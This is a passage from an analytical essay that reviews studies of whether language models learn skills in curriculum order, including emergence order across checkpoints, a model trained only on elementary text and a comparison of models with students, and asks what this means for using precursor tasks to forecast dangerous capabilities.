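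Other composite tasks have shortcuts. One asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. For "hello" the answer is "h", from "hola", but "hello" also starts with "h". A model that can't translate could pass such questions whenever the English and Spanish words start with the same letter, as they often do. The composite task also requires only one correct letter, while the simple translation task requires the whole word. The composite task is an exception to the prerequisite order if the higher skill is defined as passing this test, but not if it is defined as translating a word and then picking out a letter.

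Some of the 54 successes mean little. A composite task that emerges at the same checkpoint as its components counts as a success, although the components' emergence couldn't have been used to predict it in advance. Such ties are likely because Liu and colleagues used only about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training. A composite task that never emerges can't break the order, because it can't emerge before its components. Fourteen of the 38 composite tasks involve spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on those throughout training.

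Liu and colleagues also compared the order in which tasks emerged in different models. The order was similar for every pair, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 and an average of 0.81. Two models from the same family scored 0.87 even though one had trained mostly on ordinary language and the other more on computer code. This result is separate from the one about components, because two models can agree perfectly while both learn a composite task before its parts. It suggests that an evaluator may learn more from the order in which earlier models acquired skills than from an expert's view of the order models should follow.

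However, the agreement depends on using the same pass mark for every model. When Liu and colleagues set the mark at a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair it was only 0.08. For example, suppose a weak model's best score on a translation task is 20 percent and a strong model's is 95 percent. With the mark at 80 percent of the best score, the weak model passes at 16 percent, perhaps very early in training, while the strong one has to reach 76 percent. Liu and colleagues think a fixed mark better reflects when a model becomes able to do the task, which is reasonable and matches how evaluators usually set thresholds. But a fixed mark may also raise the agreement between weak models, because all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. Two models that fail the same tasks then agree about a large part of the list, but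 this is not evidence that they learn tasks in the same order.

Evaluators would most like to predict when a model will gain a combined skill from how its component skills are developing. Liu and colleagues tried something close to this. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered, and predicted the learning curve of one composite task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Their predictions of accuracy were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they could use other composite tasks for comparison, and by about 24 points when they used only simple tasks. The method uses only prompts that the model answered correctly, so it can't forecast a task that no model can do yet.

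### A model trained only on elementary-school text

Models usually train on text from every level of difficulty at once, so nobody can say exactly what a model had read before it learned to divide. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, solved this problem by controlling the training text. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages to keep only material suitable for children up to fifth grade, which left 88 billion tokens. On one set of graded reading passages, the filters kept about 35 percent of the elementary passages and none of the harder ones. The researchers then trained a model with 5 billion parameters on the filtered text and, for comparison, a model of the same size on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, the model trained on filtered text answered that it is "a cat with two faces".

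Li and colleagues tested both models on an adapted version of MathCAMPS. LittleLearner, the restricted model, did about as well as the other model on elementary problems but fell further behind as the grade level rose. Within elementary arithmetic, however, it did better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, which schools teach first.

Li and colleagues partly blame the grade labels. Neighboring Common Core standards can cover the same operation and differ mainly in how fluently a pupil should perform it, which matters to a teacher but may be irrelevant to a language model. Another possible reason is the number of steps. Working out 7,384 ÷ 8 = 923 by the written method takes three small divisions, while 4,032 ÷ 84 = 48 takes only two. A pupil finds the second harder because she has to judge how many 84s go into 403. A model that has seen many products of two-digit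 numbers may make that judgment easily and be more likely to go wrong in a longer calculation.

The result is not an exception to the claim that the lower skill is necessary for the higher one. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of division problems with large divisors and 50 percent of those with one-digit divisors. It can do both kinds some of the time, so the scores don't show that it has one skill and lacks the other. The result does show that a model can pass two tests in a different order from the one in which schools teach the skills. With a pass mark of 55 percent, this model would pass the test of the supposed higher skill and fail the test of the lower one.

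In the rest of the study, Li and colleagues tested whether LittleLearner could get past fifth grade with the lower skills alone. They trained versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The larger versions did much better on elementary problems and somewhat better on sixth- and seventh-grade ones, which still use a lot of elementary arithmetic, but all three scored close to zero on eighth-grade problems. Reinforcement learning helped only slightly with problems beyond fifth grade, whether the practice problems were elementary or more advanced. Worked examples in the prompt did not make up for the missing material either. Even with 1,024 attempts at each eighth-grade problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model.

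So mastering the lower skills was not enough to learn the higher ones, at least for a small model and the amounts of extra training that Li and colleagues tried. This is consistent with Arora and Goyal's theory that larger models can combine skills in ways they have never seen, because eighth-grade algebra introduces new ideas as well as new combinations. A model may therefore pass a precursor task in an evaluation and still be far from the dangerous capability if its training text contains little about that capability. However, most developers don't restrict their training text this severely.

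Testing whether a model needs arithmetic to learn algebra would require the reverse experiment, training a model on advanced mathematics but no elementary arithmetic. If it still learned algebra, arithmetic would not be a prerequisite for a model. Li and colleagues did not try this, and it would be hard to do because algebra texts contain many small sums.

### Students and models on the same questions

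The study that comes closest to testing the necessity claim is *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, by Peng Cui, Heejin Do and Mrinmaya Sachan. They gave eight language models 4,118 mathematics questions, translated into English, that 18,066 students had worked on, to see whether learners who answer a question correctly have also answered its prerequisites correctly, as knowledge space theory requires.

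Cui and colleagues identified prerequisites using New York State's mathematics standards, which list 480 skills and the dependencies between them. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose the skills each question required from this list. They counted one question as a prerequisite for another if every skill in the first was a prerequisite for some skill in the second. On average, each question had about 16 prerequisite questions.

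For every correct answer, they calculated the share of the prerequisite questions that the same learner also answered correctly. The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers for which the learner got all the prerequisites right.

| Learner | Questions right | Prerequisites right | Correct answers with all prerequisites right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |
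| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% |

Even the best model had missed at least one prerequisite for more than half of the questions it answered correctly. Students had done so for 27 percent of theirs. If every exception were real, neither group would come close to satisfying the claim that prerequisites are necessary.

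Many of these exceptions are probably false. Each correct answer has about 16 prerequisite questions, and missing any one of them counts as an exception. A student who had all the prerequisite skills but slipped on 2 percent of questions would miss at least one prerequisite 28 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Such slips alone could account for the students' figure.

Wrong labels also create false exceptions. Cui and colleagues checked 400 labels by hand and found that 79 percent were right. One question asks how many trees fit along a 24-meter road with a tree every four meters and none at either end. GPT-4.1 mini labeled it as measuring length by laying copies of a short object end to end. A model that answers six instead of five has measured correctly but forgotten about the ends, yet it would count as failing a prerequisite for every question that builds on measuring length. When Cui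 and colleagues used only the labels they had confirmed, the share with all prerequisites right rose to 55.7 percent for the best model and 81.6 percent for students. Part of this rise came from having fewer prerequisites, about eight per question.

The gap between students and the best model may also be smaller than it looks. Students on a tutoring system usually try only some of the questions, and Cui and colleagues do not explain how they treated the rest. If they left out untried questions, a student may have faced five prerequisites where a model faced 16. Students and the best model each missed about 6 percent of their prerequisites. At that rate, a learner gets all of five prerequisites right 73 percent of the time (0.94⁵) and all of 16 right 37 percent of the time (0.94¹⁶). A difference in the number of prerequisites could therefore produce most or all of the gap in the last column.

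The other two columns give better evidence that students follow the school order more closely. If prerequisites made no difference, a learner who answered a question correctly would get its prerequisites right about as often as any other question. GPT-4.1 mini came close to this, with 85.0 percent of all questions right and 86.2 percent of prerequisites. Students got 79.6 percent of all questions right but 93.6 percent of prerequisites. By the logic of Carroll's measure, which compares the number of exceptions with the number expected by chance, students had about 69 percent fewer exceptions than expected, the best model 19 percent fewer and GPT-4.1 mini 8 percent fewer.

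Cui and colleagues take the models' exceptions to the prerequisite order as a sign that the models match surface patterns instead of reasoning. They argue that a model that fails 3 + 3 but solves 3 × 3 probably did not work out the second answer. That is plausible for such a stark case, but models can also reach an answer by other sound methods. Students' answers should also follow the school order more closely simply because they learned the skills in school.

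Cui and colleagues also asked whether stronger learners can answer everything that weaker ones can. On their scale, 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means that the stronger learner's correct answers include all of the weaker one's. Groups of students scored close to 1, while GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38. The comparison is uneven because each group contained more than 5,000 students and counted as knowing a question if over half of them got it right. This averages out individual slips, whereas each model was judged only on its own answers.

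### Supplying the missing skill

Researchers can also give a model help with the prerequisite skills it lacks and test whether it then succeeds at the higher task. Cui and colleagues tried this by putting three worked problems on prerequisite skills into the prompt. On about 1,400 questions, this changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by less than one percentage point. Problems on the same skill, or with similar wording, helped more, and random problems often helped as much as prerequisite problems. If lower skills make higher ones easier to learn, as the transfer claim says, we might expect a larger effect. But this was a weak test of transfer, because three examples in a prompt are not training, and the strongest models could already do most of the prerequisites.

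In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided ten tasks involving images or video into 46 steps. Twelve models attempted each step with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with wrong answers to them. In one task, a model must work out the order of events from several camera views, which requires judging where each camera was. Giving one model the answer to a single earlier step raised its success on the whole task from 27 to 65 percent.

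Giving models the correct answers to earlier steps raised their average success from 41 to 72 percent on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. The models often had the higher skill but appeared to lack it because they had failed at something simpler, such as seeing what was in the picture. On tasks about space and time, however, nearly three-quarters of their errors remained even with the correct earlier answers.

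Hu and colleagues also found that supplying only the most useful earlier answer gave 84 percent of the benefit of supplying all of them. That answer rarely came from the step the model did worst on by itself, so monitoring a model's weakest component would usually miss the most useful one.

If a model lacks only one step of a dangerous task, a test for that step would give no warning before the model could do the whole task. An evaluator can find such cases by giving the model the missing answers in a safe version of the task, which shows how close it is to succeeding.

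The results need some caution because wrong answers also improved performance on reasoning tasks for ten of the twelve models. A wrong answer may still show a model which steps to take, so success with help doesn't always mean the model lacked the content of that help. Hu and colleagues also tested only what a model needs to perform a task (the "but for" question), not what it needs to learn one.

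### How the results fit together

Models can gain skills in roughly the order schools teach them and still show frequent exceptions, because the match comes mostly from skills taught far apart. For example, models predictably learn to add before they learn to solve equations. They are much more likely to reverse the order of skills that schools teach only a few months apart.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model learns each skill at its place in the curriculum, plus or minus a random shift with a standard deviation of 1.5 grades. Across kindergarten to eighth grade, the correlation between the model's order and the school's would be about 0.84. The closer two skills are in the curriculum, the more likely the model would be to learn them in the wrong order.

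| Distance between two skills in the curriculum | Chance that the model learns them in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Half a grade | 41% |
| One grade | 32% |
| Three grades | 8% |
| Six grades | 0.2% |

If model skills behave like this, the precursor tasks closest to a dangerous capability are also the ones models are most likely to learn after it. Using several precursors at moderate distances from the capability would be a reasonable compromise.

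How similar the order looks across models also depends on whether it is measured by task or by individual question. Liu and colleagues mostly averaged over more than a hundred questions per task, which reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, and found that the order was similar across models. Cui and colleagues relied on individual questions and found that the orders for some models had little in common. White criticized studies of students in 1973 for using one question per skill, and the same fault makes models look less orderly than they may be.

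Pass marks and wording can create exceptions in either kind of study, but they can't explain all of them. GPT-4.1 mini's answers to harder questions were almost unrelated to its answers on their prerequisites. Unless slips or labeling errors were very common, they would weaken a strong connection but not erase it. The safest reading is that the order claim holds for models as a broad tendency, but the necessity claim has failed too often on particular links to be assumed for a new one. None of these studies properly measured lead time.

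### What a clean record would show

Suppose an evaluator finds a precursor task with no exceptions. Twenty models have the higher skill, and all twenty also have the lower one. The true rate of exceptions could still be substantial. If it were 14 percent, each model would have an 86 percent chance of fitting the order, and the chance that all twenty did would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. Statisticians conventionally treat 5 percent as the limit of what chance can plausibly explain, so a clean record of twenty rules out rates above about 14 percent and nothing lower. In general, the highest rate that a clean record of *n* independent models leaves open is

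1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent models with no exception | Highest true rate of exceptions still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But one exception in seven is too many for an evaluator who has to rely on a single precursor.

The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, which they rarely are. Developers often train a series of models on similar text with similar methods, and some train models on the outputs of others. If this shared training leads one model to follow the order, related models will probably follow it too, so a second version of the same model adds little evidence. The ten models that Liu and colleagues tested came from four families. If each family counts only once, a perfect record from all ten would have ruled out only exception rates above 53 percent.

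A test of a prerequisite order can only use models that already have the higher skill. If that skill is a dangerous capability, the evaluator wants a warning before models have it, so she can't wait to collect twenty such models.

She can instead check how often links of a given kind fail across many pairs of harmless skills. Liu and colleagues' 76 cases are a start, and they include 22 failures, some of them false. This approach works only if the harmless pairs resemble the dangerous one, and so far they don't resemble it much. The studies tested school mathematics, spelling, translation and short questions about pictures, and almost all of these skills end in a brief answer that is right or wrong. The researchers followed the training of only small models, with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the evidence about order comes from pretraining. Breaking into a defended network takes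 many steps, with tools, against people who may respond, and a model may acquire much of that ability in post-training. An exception rate for capital letters and gerunds therefore neither rules out the unexpected routes that worried Barnett and Thiergart nor shows that they are common.
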